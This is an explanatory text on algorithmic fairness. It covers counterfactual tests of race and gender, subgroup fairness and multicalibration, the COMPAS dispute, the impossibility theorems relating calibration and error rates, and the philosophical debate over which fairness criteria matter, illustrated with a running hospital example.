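In written records, even the stated gender or race is hard to change on its own. The rule in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps words such as "woman" and "man" or "black" and "white", but keeps phrases like "White House". It leaves names and indirect clues unchanged, and it also swaps words that refer to other people in the text. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency-room cases, changes a patient's gender and first name together. It also tests each change separately, which can show whether the model responds to the gender or the name. In the gender-only test, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

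An output may also change for reasons unrelated to the characteristic. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that rewording 919 medical cases without changing their meaning altered a language model's answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender did. A tester therefore needs to measure how often edits that preserve meaning change the output before attributing a change to the characteristic.

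### Can race change while everything else stays fixed?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the idea of changing a person's sex or race in a causal model. Such models assume *modularity*, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without affecting the others. They compare sex to religion. A diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. They argue that these are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics worshipped at a temple on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would mean something else. In the same way, the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of sex apart from such associations.

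The same difficulty arises in experiments with job applications. In one well-known experiment, applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant called Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If a researcher changes Jamal's race to white but keeps his name and university, the name and university no longer mean the same thing to an employer.

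Kusner and colleagues reply that changing race in a model is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, such as changing an employer's perception of it. Mossé and colleagues develop a fuller answer, treating race as a summary of lower-level features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though nobody can change its redness without changing its crimson colour. Likewise, race can be a cause even though one can change it only by changing some of the features that make it up.

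This answer keeps causal tests usable but makes them depend on a list of the features that constitute race. Mossé and colleagues accept that drawing up the list involves moral judgement and that different lists can lead to different verdicts. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also argues that a tester must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider. A result such as "changing the name and the stated race did not change the output" is therefore clearer than "race did not affect the output".

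### Groups within groups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that a model can treat all races alike and both sexes alike while treating combinations of race and sex very differently. The table applies the paper's example to 2,000 patients.

| Flagged | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
| White patients | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
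| Total | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 |

Demographic parity holds for race and for sex, since the model flags 50% of each racial group and 50% of each sex. But it flags every white woman and no Black women. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they trained standard models on real data.

Requiring equal rates in every possible subgroup would be hopeless, because any imperfect model mistreats the group made up of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues instead choose a family of groups that simple rules can define, such as "women over 65 with a disability". Their *subgroup fairness* requires, for every group in the family,

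(group's share of the population) × (gap between its flag rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance. For Black women in the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A similar condition covers false positive rates.

These definitions multiply a group's gap by its share of the population because nobody can estimate rates reliably in tiny groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that this protects small minorities least. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member. The rule can also discourage data collection, because a gap of 70 percentage points passes if the group is 1% of the data (0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007) but fails if it is 2% (0.014).

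### Why the worst-treated subgroup is hard to find

Checking one subgroup is easy, but there may be too many to check them all. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, a rule defining a subgroup can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each one, which gives about 3.5 billion subgroups.

A cleverer search would have to solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe is hard. Any sizeable group that the model treats differently provides a rule for predicting the model's decisions from protected characteristics, so searching for such a group means trying to learn such a rule. In the table, someone who knows only the overall flag rate can guess a patient's flag correctly half the time, while someone who guesses "not flagged" for Black women and "flagged" for everyone else is right 75% of the time.

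Kearns and colleagues proved that, conversely, an efficient method for finding mistreated subgroups could be used for *weak agnostic learning*. This means finding a rule that predicts better than guessing whenever some rule in the family does so by a larger margin, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can always do this in a reasonable time, even for simple families such as combinations of yes-or-no characteristics.

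That result concerns the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search real data on crime in US communities, with 18 protected characteristics, and trained models that were approximately fair to the subgroups they searched. If such a search finds a mistreated subgroup, anyone can confirm it by computing one rate, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

Stronger assumptions about the data make auditing somewhat easier. Hsu (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, found an efficient audit for characteristics that follow a bell curve, when each group consists of everyone for whom some weighted sum of characteristics is above zero. Hsu also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can guarantee a useful result if the cutoff can be any number. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous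 Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends hardness results to groups with a cutoff of zero. Race and sex do not follow bell curves, so the efficient audit has limited use in practice.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to calibration. A score is *multicalibrated* if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen family, including overlapping groups. This rules out giving everyone in a group the group's average score, as long as the family includes the subgroups whose differences the average hides.

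Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, and divide the range of scores into narrow bands.
2. Take one group in the family and one band, and find the members of the group whose scores are in that band. Skip the band if it contains too few of them.
3. Compare their average score with the share of them who have the outcome.
4. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, shift all their scores by that difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
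5. Repeat for every group and band until a complete pass requires no changes. Then replace each score with the average in its band.

Suppose the family consists of the hospital's two groups of 1,000 patients and everyone over 65. The algorithm first lowers all scores in group A to 0.3 and all scores in group B to 0.1, the groups' base rates. It then checks the over-65s who score 0.3. If there are 400 of them and half are sick, it raises their scores to 0.5. Only 100 of the 600 younger patients in group A are then sick, so the next pass lowers their scores from 0.3 to 0.17. If 10% of the over-65s in group B are sick, their scores need no correction.

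The process always ends, because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount. Adding groups to the family increases the time needed to check them but not the maximum number of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that speeding up this search in general is as hard as weak agnostic learning. Repeated checks on the same patients could fit the scores to chance patterns in that sample, so the algorithm adds random noise to the comparisons, a technique from privacy research, to make the result hold for new patients.

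Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy and can improve it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering Ashkenazi patients' scores to equalise error rates would make the predictions less accurate, and giving all of them the same high score would ignore differences between them. A multicalibrated score must be accurate within the group as well as between groups.

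It is accurate only about the recorded outcome, however, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method does not address unfair data.

An auditor also needs a set of groups, data on who belongs to them and enough cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, with many groups, halving the permitted error requires about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that many engineers at a company using multicalibration struggled to say which groups to protect. It offers a method that is easier to adopt because engineers don't have to list the groups, but an auditor still has to know which groups the method covers before relying on the result.

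*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) addresses missing data on group membership. Its method estimates who belongs to each group from other information, then uses the error rate of those estimates to calculate an upper limit on the model's calibration error for the real groups. For a model that predicts whether working adults in California earn over $50,000, the method certified a calibration error of at most about 0.21 without data on each person's race. This guarantee is loose and depends on knowing how often the group estimates are wrong.

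## Why can the group definitions not all be satisfied together?

The hospital's model satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity and predictive parity. No model that flags anyone could satisfy all three for these patients, because the disease is three times as common in group A as in group B. Darlington proved a conflict of this kind for school and employment tests in 1971. Researchers proved the modern versions while trying to explain how both sides in the COMPAS dispute could have correct figures.

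### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores to later criminal records. The following table, from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

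| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |

If a medium or high rating counts as a flag, the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. COMPAS gave a low rating to 48% of the white defendants who reoffended and 28% of the Black defendants who did.

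Northpointe replied that flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates in both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the score was also approximately calibrated. ProPublica answered that the test might serve its customers, mainly judges, but that things look very different to a defendant it wrongly classifies as a future criminal.

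Some critics blamed the unequal error rates on the cutoff and argued that only scores above 7 should count as high-risk. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) tried the whole range of cutoffs and found that the error rates were unequal throughout.

### Why equally reliable flags mean unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that the gap follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for its true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × TPR of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

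FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the hospital wants a flag in group B to be as reliable as one in group A, where the PPV is 77%, while still finding 80% of group B's sick patients. The equation gives 0.111 × 0.292 × 0.8 = 0.026, so group B's false positive rate has to fall from 10% to about 2.6%, while group A's stays at 10%. Group B would then have 23 false alarms instead of 90. The hospital could instead make group A's flags as unreliable as group B's. That would raise group A's false positive rate to 39%, and 270 healthy patients would get a needless follow-up test instead of 70.

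In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white defendants who did. Equal predictive values would therefore have made some gap in error rates unavoidable, though not necessarily one of this size.

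Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap would affect sentencing. If judges added 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flagged, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend. This is the 21-percentage-point difference in false positive rates multiplied by 12 months.

A data error affected one side's figures more than the other's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing the dataset had inflated the share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, but it had a larger effect on the PPV, which depends on the mix of outcomes. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, correcting the base rate in the equation lowers the PPV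 for all defendants from 61% to about 52%.

### The same conflict for whole scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration within groups together with *balance*, which requires that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. Balance is weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match.

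The proof takes three steps:

1. In a calibrated score, a fraction s of the people who score s have the outcome. A group's average score therefore equals its base rate, p.
2. Let m₁ be the average score of the group's members who have the outcome, and m₀ the average score of those who do not. Then p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, which rearranges to m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁).
3. Balance requires m₁ and m₀ to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, so the equation can hold in both groups only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0.

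Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the score predicts perfectly. The other exception is when the two groups have equal base rates, which makes their equations identical. An imperfect score can then meet all the conditions. For example, giving everyone the base rate meets them, though that score is useless for telling people apart.

The calibrated score that could have produced the hospital's flags illustrates the conflict. Among sick patients, it averages 0.65 in group A and 0.44 in group B. Among healthy patients, it averages 0.15 in group A and 0.06 in group B. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to doctors who estimate risks by hand.

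Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can often satisfy half of the balance condition, such as giving sick patients the same average score in both groups, but that no method does better than withholding information at random. Their algorithm takes the group with the better predictions and replaces the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. To bring the average for group A's sick patients down from 0.65 to 0.44, the hospital would have to give 61% of group A's patients the base rate of 0.3, whatever their records contained. The score would still be calibrated, but the average among group A's healthy patients would rise from 0.15 to 0.24, widening the gap with group B.

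The hospital cannot equalise the healthy patients' average scores unless it finds a better score for group A. Even a useless calibrated score, which gives everyone in group B 0.1, leaves the average for group B's healthy patients below group A's 0.15. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to withholding predictions at random. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

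### The other pairs

When base rates differ between groups, any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict.

When two groups have different base rates, independence and separation can both hold only if the score has no predictive value. If the groups have the same error rates, their flag rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference between their base rates. For the hospital, that is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points, the gap between flag rates of 31% and 17%. The gap closes only if TPR equals FPR, which means sick patients are no more likely than healthy ones to be flagged.

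Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. One third of its 6,000 older applicants and one tenth of its 2,000 younger applicants would repay on time. The bank's model satisfies both statistical parity (also called demographic parity) and equalized odds by selecting, in each age group, 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Selecting applicants at random would also satisfy both. Many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it needs no data on outcomes. Bargh and colleagues advise checking whether base rates differ between groups before enforcing it.

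Independence requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and sufficiency requires each score to carry the same chance of disease in both. Together, these imply that the groups contain the same share of sick patients, so no score can satisfy both definitions when the shares differ.

### How accuracy limits total unfairness

These theorems show when unfairness must be above zero, but not how large it must be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an equation for the amount. The equation applies to any score that is calibrated for the whole population, even if it is not calibrated within each group.

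They measure three kinds of gap between groups: in the average score of people with the outcome, in the average score of people without it, and in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Each gap gets a weight, which is the fraction of the population it concerns multiplied by each group's share of those people. The weighted gaps add up to the total unfairness, and

total unfairness = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − group A's share of people without it)

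The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Group A has 300 of the hospital's 400 sick patients (0.75) and 700 of its 1,600 healthy patients (0.4375), a difference of 0.3125. A score with a mean squared error of 0.10 therefore has a total unfairness of 0.3125 × 0.10, or about 0.031, however its developers built it.

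The proof uses covariance (Cov), which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and variance (Var), which measures how spread out one quantity is. Let G be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, let d be the difference in shares, and let I and M be the weighted gaps in average scores and in the meaning of scores. Then

Cov(Y, G) = d × Var(Y)

Cov(Y, G) = M + Cov(R, G)

Cov(R, G) = I + d × Var(R)

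The second line splits the association between outcome and group into what remains among people with the same score (M) and what the score captures. The third line similarly splits the association between score and group, using outcome in place of score. Combining the lines gives I + M = d × (Var(Y) − Var(R)). If the score is calibrated overall, Var(Y) − Var(R) equals its mean squared error.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows because the total can be zero only if the error is zero or the groups have equal base rates. To show what a choice between definitions amounts to, the table applies the equation to the hospital's calibrated score and to its flags alone, treated as a two-valued score.

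| | Mean squared error | Total unfairness | From unequal average scores | From scores that mean different things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Flags alone | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |

The calibrated score is unfair only in that its averages differ between groups, while the flags, which satisfy equalized odds, are unfair only in that their predictive values differ between groups.

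For yes-or-no outcomes, Elzayn and Goldin's equation implies that greater accuracy goes with less total unfairness. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to another, and one that reduces accuracy adds to the total. For example, when random changes made the hospital's more accurate original model satisfy equalized odds, its mean squared error rose from 0.070 to 0.091 and its total unfairness from 0.022 to 0.029. The trade-off people often describe between fairness and accuracy can arise when a model has to satisfy one particular definition, as with the lender who gave up a fifth of the maximum profit to satisfy equalized odds.

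Elzayn and Goldin saw the same pattern when they trained models on the COMPAS data. Giving a model more information about each defendant reduced total unfairness. Standard methods for improving fairness tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, and the total grew.

However, the total is a net figure, so a gap that favours group A can cancel one that disfavours it. The total can therefore be small even when individual gaps are large, and a more accurate model can be worse on the measure that matters most to the people it affects. The total also does not reflect label bias, because it is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct.

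### Allowing small differences

In practice, few people insist that rates match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can approximately satisfy their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions nearly perfect, but they did not explore how many models this allows. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that accepting approximate matches often leaves plenty of models to choose from.

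They began with a version of the problem that replaces PPV with accuracy, the share of people whom the model classifies correctly. Suppose base rates differ by g, and the false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy may each differ by up to t. The fraction of all possible combinations of false positive and false negative rates that qualify is then

4t/g − 4t²/g²

With a base-rate gap of 20 percentage points and a tolerance of five points, that is 75%. But equal accuracy is a much weaker requirement than equal predictive values. The hospital's model qualifies because its accuracy is 87% in group A and 89% in group B, yet its predictive values differ by 30 points.

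Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the feasible combinations for the harder version with PPV. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were still feasible when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

The hospital could keep all three rates within five points by finding 80% of the sick patients in each group with only 53 false alarms in group A and 24 in group B. That would take a much better model than its present one, which raises 70 and 90. Even then, the false positive rates would be 7.6% and 2.7%, so a healthy patient in group A would be almost three times as likely as one in group B to get a false alarm.

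Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for lists of people to flag that kept the three rates close when 30% of the flags were wrong. For employment in New York, where base rates for racial groups ranged from 42% to 50%, they found suitable lists of every length. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists containing 5% to 10% of the patients worked. No list worked for a German exam with base rates of 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones, which are close to the hospital's figures. The searches used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag, so a model that sees only the records might not find a suitable list even where one exists.

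Dividing people by race and sex together makes the problem harder, because base rates differ at least as much between the smaller groups as between the larger groups that contain them.

### Asking different things of scores and flags

A calibrated score can produce flags that satisfy equalized odds, as in the hospital example. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when this is possible with the same cutoff for everyone.

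They proved that a calibrated score can produce a given set of flags exactly when, in every group, the PPV is at least the cutoff and the share of unflagged people who have the outcome is below it. In the hospital, 8.7% of group A's unflagged patients are sick, and group B's PPV is 47%. A calibrated score could therefore produce the hospital's flags at any cutoff between those two figures, but not at one half, which is the right cutoff if a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful. For group B's PPV to reach one half, the true positive rate would have to be at least nine times the false positive rate, and the hospital's is eight times.

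Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and produced calibrated scores with equal error rates for Black and white defendants at a cutoff of 0.54. ProPublica's criterion, equal error rates, is therefore compatible with calibration, which some of ProPublica's critics had cited. It remains incompatible with predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe used.

The method also has to alter some people's scores at random. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post, explains why this is hard to avoid. Each threshold a hospital could set gives a group a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and plotting these pairs gives a curve for each group. For both rates to be exactly equal across two groups, their curves have to meet at the chosen rates. If the model predicts better for one group, the curves generally don't meet there, so the hospital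 has to make that group's predictions worse to equalize the rates.

Better information reduces the loss from satisfying a fairness definition. Reich and Vijaykumar simulated a lender using survey data with over 1,800 entries per person. Using the most accurate score, the lender approved 80% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66% of those without it. With their method, the lender approved 73% of both groups, and its average loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving out sensitive information instead, as lenders commonly do, reduced the approval rates to 60% and 52% and raised the loss to 0.591.

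### Changing the outcome

The impossibility theorems concern yes-or-no outcomes, but Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. Suppose a disease has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally common, and a test shows only whether a patient's severity is above one half. Each patient's score is the average severity for their test result, either 0.25 or 0.75. Suppose also that group A makes up 90% of the patients above one half and 10% of those below, and that group membership is otherwise unrelated to severity. Then patients with the same score have the same average severity in both groups, and patients with the same severity have the same score. Both conditions hold even though group A is much sicker and the score is far from perfect. This depends on the test capturing the whole connection between group and severity, which real tests seldom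 do.

Another possibility is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers people who choose what to do based on how a model will classify them. Suppose an agency fines businesses that its model flags for breaking a safety rule. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, breaking the rule makes a fine 70 percentage points more likely. A fine of $1,000 therefore adds $700 to the average cost of breaking the rule, and businesses that can comply for less than $700 will do so. If compliance is more expensive in group A, more of its businesses will break the rule.

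Penn and Patty's method first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising, and then adjusts the size of the fine for each group until both groups break the rule equally often. Because the base rates are then equal, the flags satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. However, two businesses with the same flag can pay different fines. Penn and Patty note that governments already accept something similar when they scale fines to income, and that in some circumstances the fines can be equal too. The method works only if people change their conduct, because a business that merely learns to look compliant does not change the base rate. The method is little help to the hospital, since patients usually cannot choose whether to have a disease.

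## Which definition, if any, does fairness require?

When base rates differ between groups, every imperfect model violates some of the group definitions of fairness. This makes fair prediction impossible only if fairness requires all of those definitions. Many scholars have concluded that it is impossible and that developers can only choose between kinds of unfairness, but philosophers have disputed whether fairness requires any of the definitions.

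### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that fairness requires at most one of the usual statistical criteria, calibration within groups. He described a predictor that is plainly fair and checked which criteria it violates. One fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require that criterion.

In his example, each person receives a weighted coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the label as the score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the room. No other method could be expected to predict as well.

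Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. Ten of the 20 people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility proofs do not apply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
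| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms because each score is the coin's true chance. Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature, and the predictor violates the other ten. Yet it treats nobody unfairly on the basis of their room. In reply to the objection that these predictions could not be unfair because nothing depends on them, he says that attaching prizes and penalties to them would create plenty of luck but no unfairness to either room.

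The example is extreme. If 40 people with these coins were randomly assigned to two rooms of 20, exactly this split would occur about once in 138 billion attempts. In large groups, random assignment would make the error rates almost equal. The argument still holds, because it requires only a possible case, but an auditor who finds a large gap between large groups cannot attribute it to random assignment. Something about the groups, the data or the model must explain it. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can be some evidence of unfairness, and that races, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and influence both how people behave and what their records contain.

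Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters for machine learning. One can toss a single coin a thousand times to learn its chance of landing heads, but nobody can do that with a person. Models predict what one person will do from data about other people, and such predictions might have to meet further conditions to be fair. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, responds with a different example, in which a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same weighting, and each coin's label is based on how other coins in its batch have landed. The predictions rely on data about other coins and the rates still differ between the rooms, yet the predictor still seems fair. This answers the objection as Hertweck states it, but not the worry that race influences people's lives in ways that a room does not influence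 a coin.

### How the spread of risk affects error rates

The error rates differ because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B contains only close calls. Ian Ayres described this problem, called *infra-marginality*, in 2002 in research on police practices, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel brought it into the debate on machine learning in 2018. An error rate averages over everyone with a given outcome, including people far from the threshold, so it depends on both how risk is spread within a group and how the model treats the group.

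The hospital's calibrated score shows how large the effect can be. With a threshold of 0.4, the hospital finds 80% of the sick patients in each group. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds 77% of them in group A and 24% in group B. In both cases it applies one score and one threshold to everyone. The rates differ at 0.5 because only 20 patients in group A score 0.4, compared with 140 in group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore compare marginal cases. In their view, the least suspicious Black person a model flags should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. An auditor who agrees would compare outcomes among people just above the threshold. At the hospital's threshold of 0.4, these are the patients who score 0.4, and 40% of them are sick in each group. The philosopher Robert Long argues that people wrongly flagged by a calibrated score can complain about the mistake,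 but that their group's higher false positive rate alone doesn't show they faced a greater risk because of their group.

This defence works less well for people than for coins, because a coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads, while a patient's score reflects only what the hospital has recorded. Patients in group B may look like close calls because the hospital knows less about them. A developer can also create close calls by discarding information about group B, as an earlier example showed. Before attributing unequal error rates to the spread of risk, an auditor would need to check whether better data would turn one group's close calls into clear cases.

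### Why error rates might matter anyway

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration mainly concerns what to believe, whereas error rates concern what to do. A court has to judge how bad it is to punish someone wrongly compared with letting someone go wrongly, and that judgement should not depend on race. She suggests comparing each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%), so COMPAS tended to err towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white ones. In the coin example, however, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, so unequal ratios do not prove unfairness, and Hellman treats them only as possible evidence of it.

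In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) base their argument on harm. They imagine a judge who decides on parole, and count one unit of harm for each prisoner who stays in prison but would not have reoffended. The judge uses a different threshold for each sex to equalise the error rates. A "high risk" label then means different things for men and women, but Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate, because neither sex suffers more on average.

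Their average covers only prisoners who would not have reoffended, and averages over whole groups can still differ. The hospital's false positive rates are equal, but 7% of all patients in group A and 9% of all patients in group B get a needless follow-up test. Whether equal error rates mean equal harm depends on which people the auditor averages over.

The answer also depends on what happens to the people a model flags. Fleisher cites an example from the philosopher Clinton Castro, in which a court uses a tool like COMPAS to offer defendants at high risk of violence vouchers for free anger-management counselling. Men commit more violent offences, and more of them get vouchers they do not need. The false positive rates are unequal, as in the dispute over COMPAS, but nobody seems to have grounds for complaint.

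### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Calibration has kept a special place in the debate because of the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing in every group. Suppose a university scores its applicants from 1 to 10, and among those who score 7, 70% of the men would graduate but only 60% of the women. The admissions committee would have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score. Hedden argues that using such a score seems to treat people differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, since a score that is wrong by the same amount in every group is inaccurate but not obviously unfair.

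Even if fairness requires calibration, a calibrated score can be unfair. The philosopher Benjamin Eva describes a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. Black and white applicants in the same postcode default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated. But the bank chose this method to turn away Black applicants, most of whom live in poorer areas.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the "same meaning" argument. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups and not others. The table, adapted from Hu's example, shows the chance of the outcome in eight equal-sized groups of people who all score 8 out of 10.

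| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

A score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance among Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But it corresponds to 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her chance is 80% if we consider her race or her age, 67.5% if we consider her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. A judge who learns that the score is calibrated by race still does not know which of these figures to use.

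Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and it has been a problem for theories of probability since the nineteenth century. Calibrating the score for more groups does not remove it. Even multicalibration covers only a chosen family of groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong also form a group. Hu points out that someone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and would not need the assurance of calibration.

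Hu raises the same problem for other group criteria when people use them to draw conclusions about individuals. Calibration may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding problems that need investigation. An auditor who accepts the argument would report that a score is calibrated for Black patients as a group and for white patients as a group, but not that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every patient.

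Loi and Heitz reach a more mixed conclusion, using a definition of discrimination from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, to discriminate is to treat someone worse because they belong to a socially important group, when acts of that kind leave the group worse off or express hostility or contempt. Under this definition, the judge in their parole example does not discriminate, but a film recommender does.

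A hypothetical recommender gives each user a score for each film, meant to be the user's chance of enjoying it. Watching a film is worth +1 if the user likes it and −1 if they don't, and skipping it is worth 0, so a user should watch any film with a score above 0.5. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. If Ann's chances of enjoying the films are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she gains 0.25 per film on average. Bob might watch a film that scores 0.6 when his real chance of enjoying it is 0.3, in which case he loses 0.4 on average. If this happens to men generally, the recommender makes them worse off than women.

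Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose men and women are equally likely to watch films they should have skipped, but the men have a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women have a 40% chance. Each mistake is then a loss of 0.8 for the men and 0.2 for the women. Loi and Heitz suggest that calibration is likely to matter most when people use raw scores to make decisions for themselves. By that reasoning, it would matter more for a risk score that patients consult when choosing a treatment than for a yes-or-no flag that a hospital acts on.

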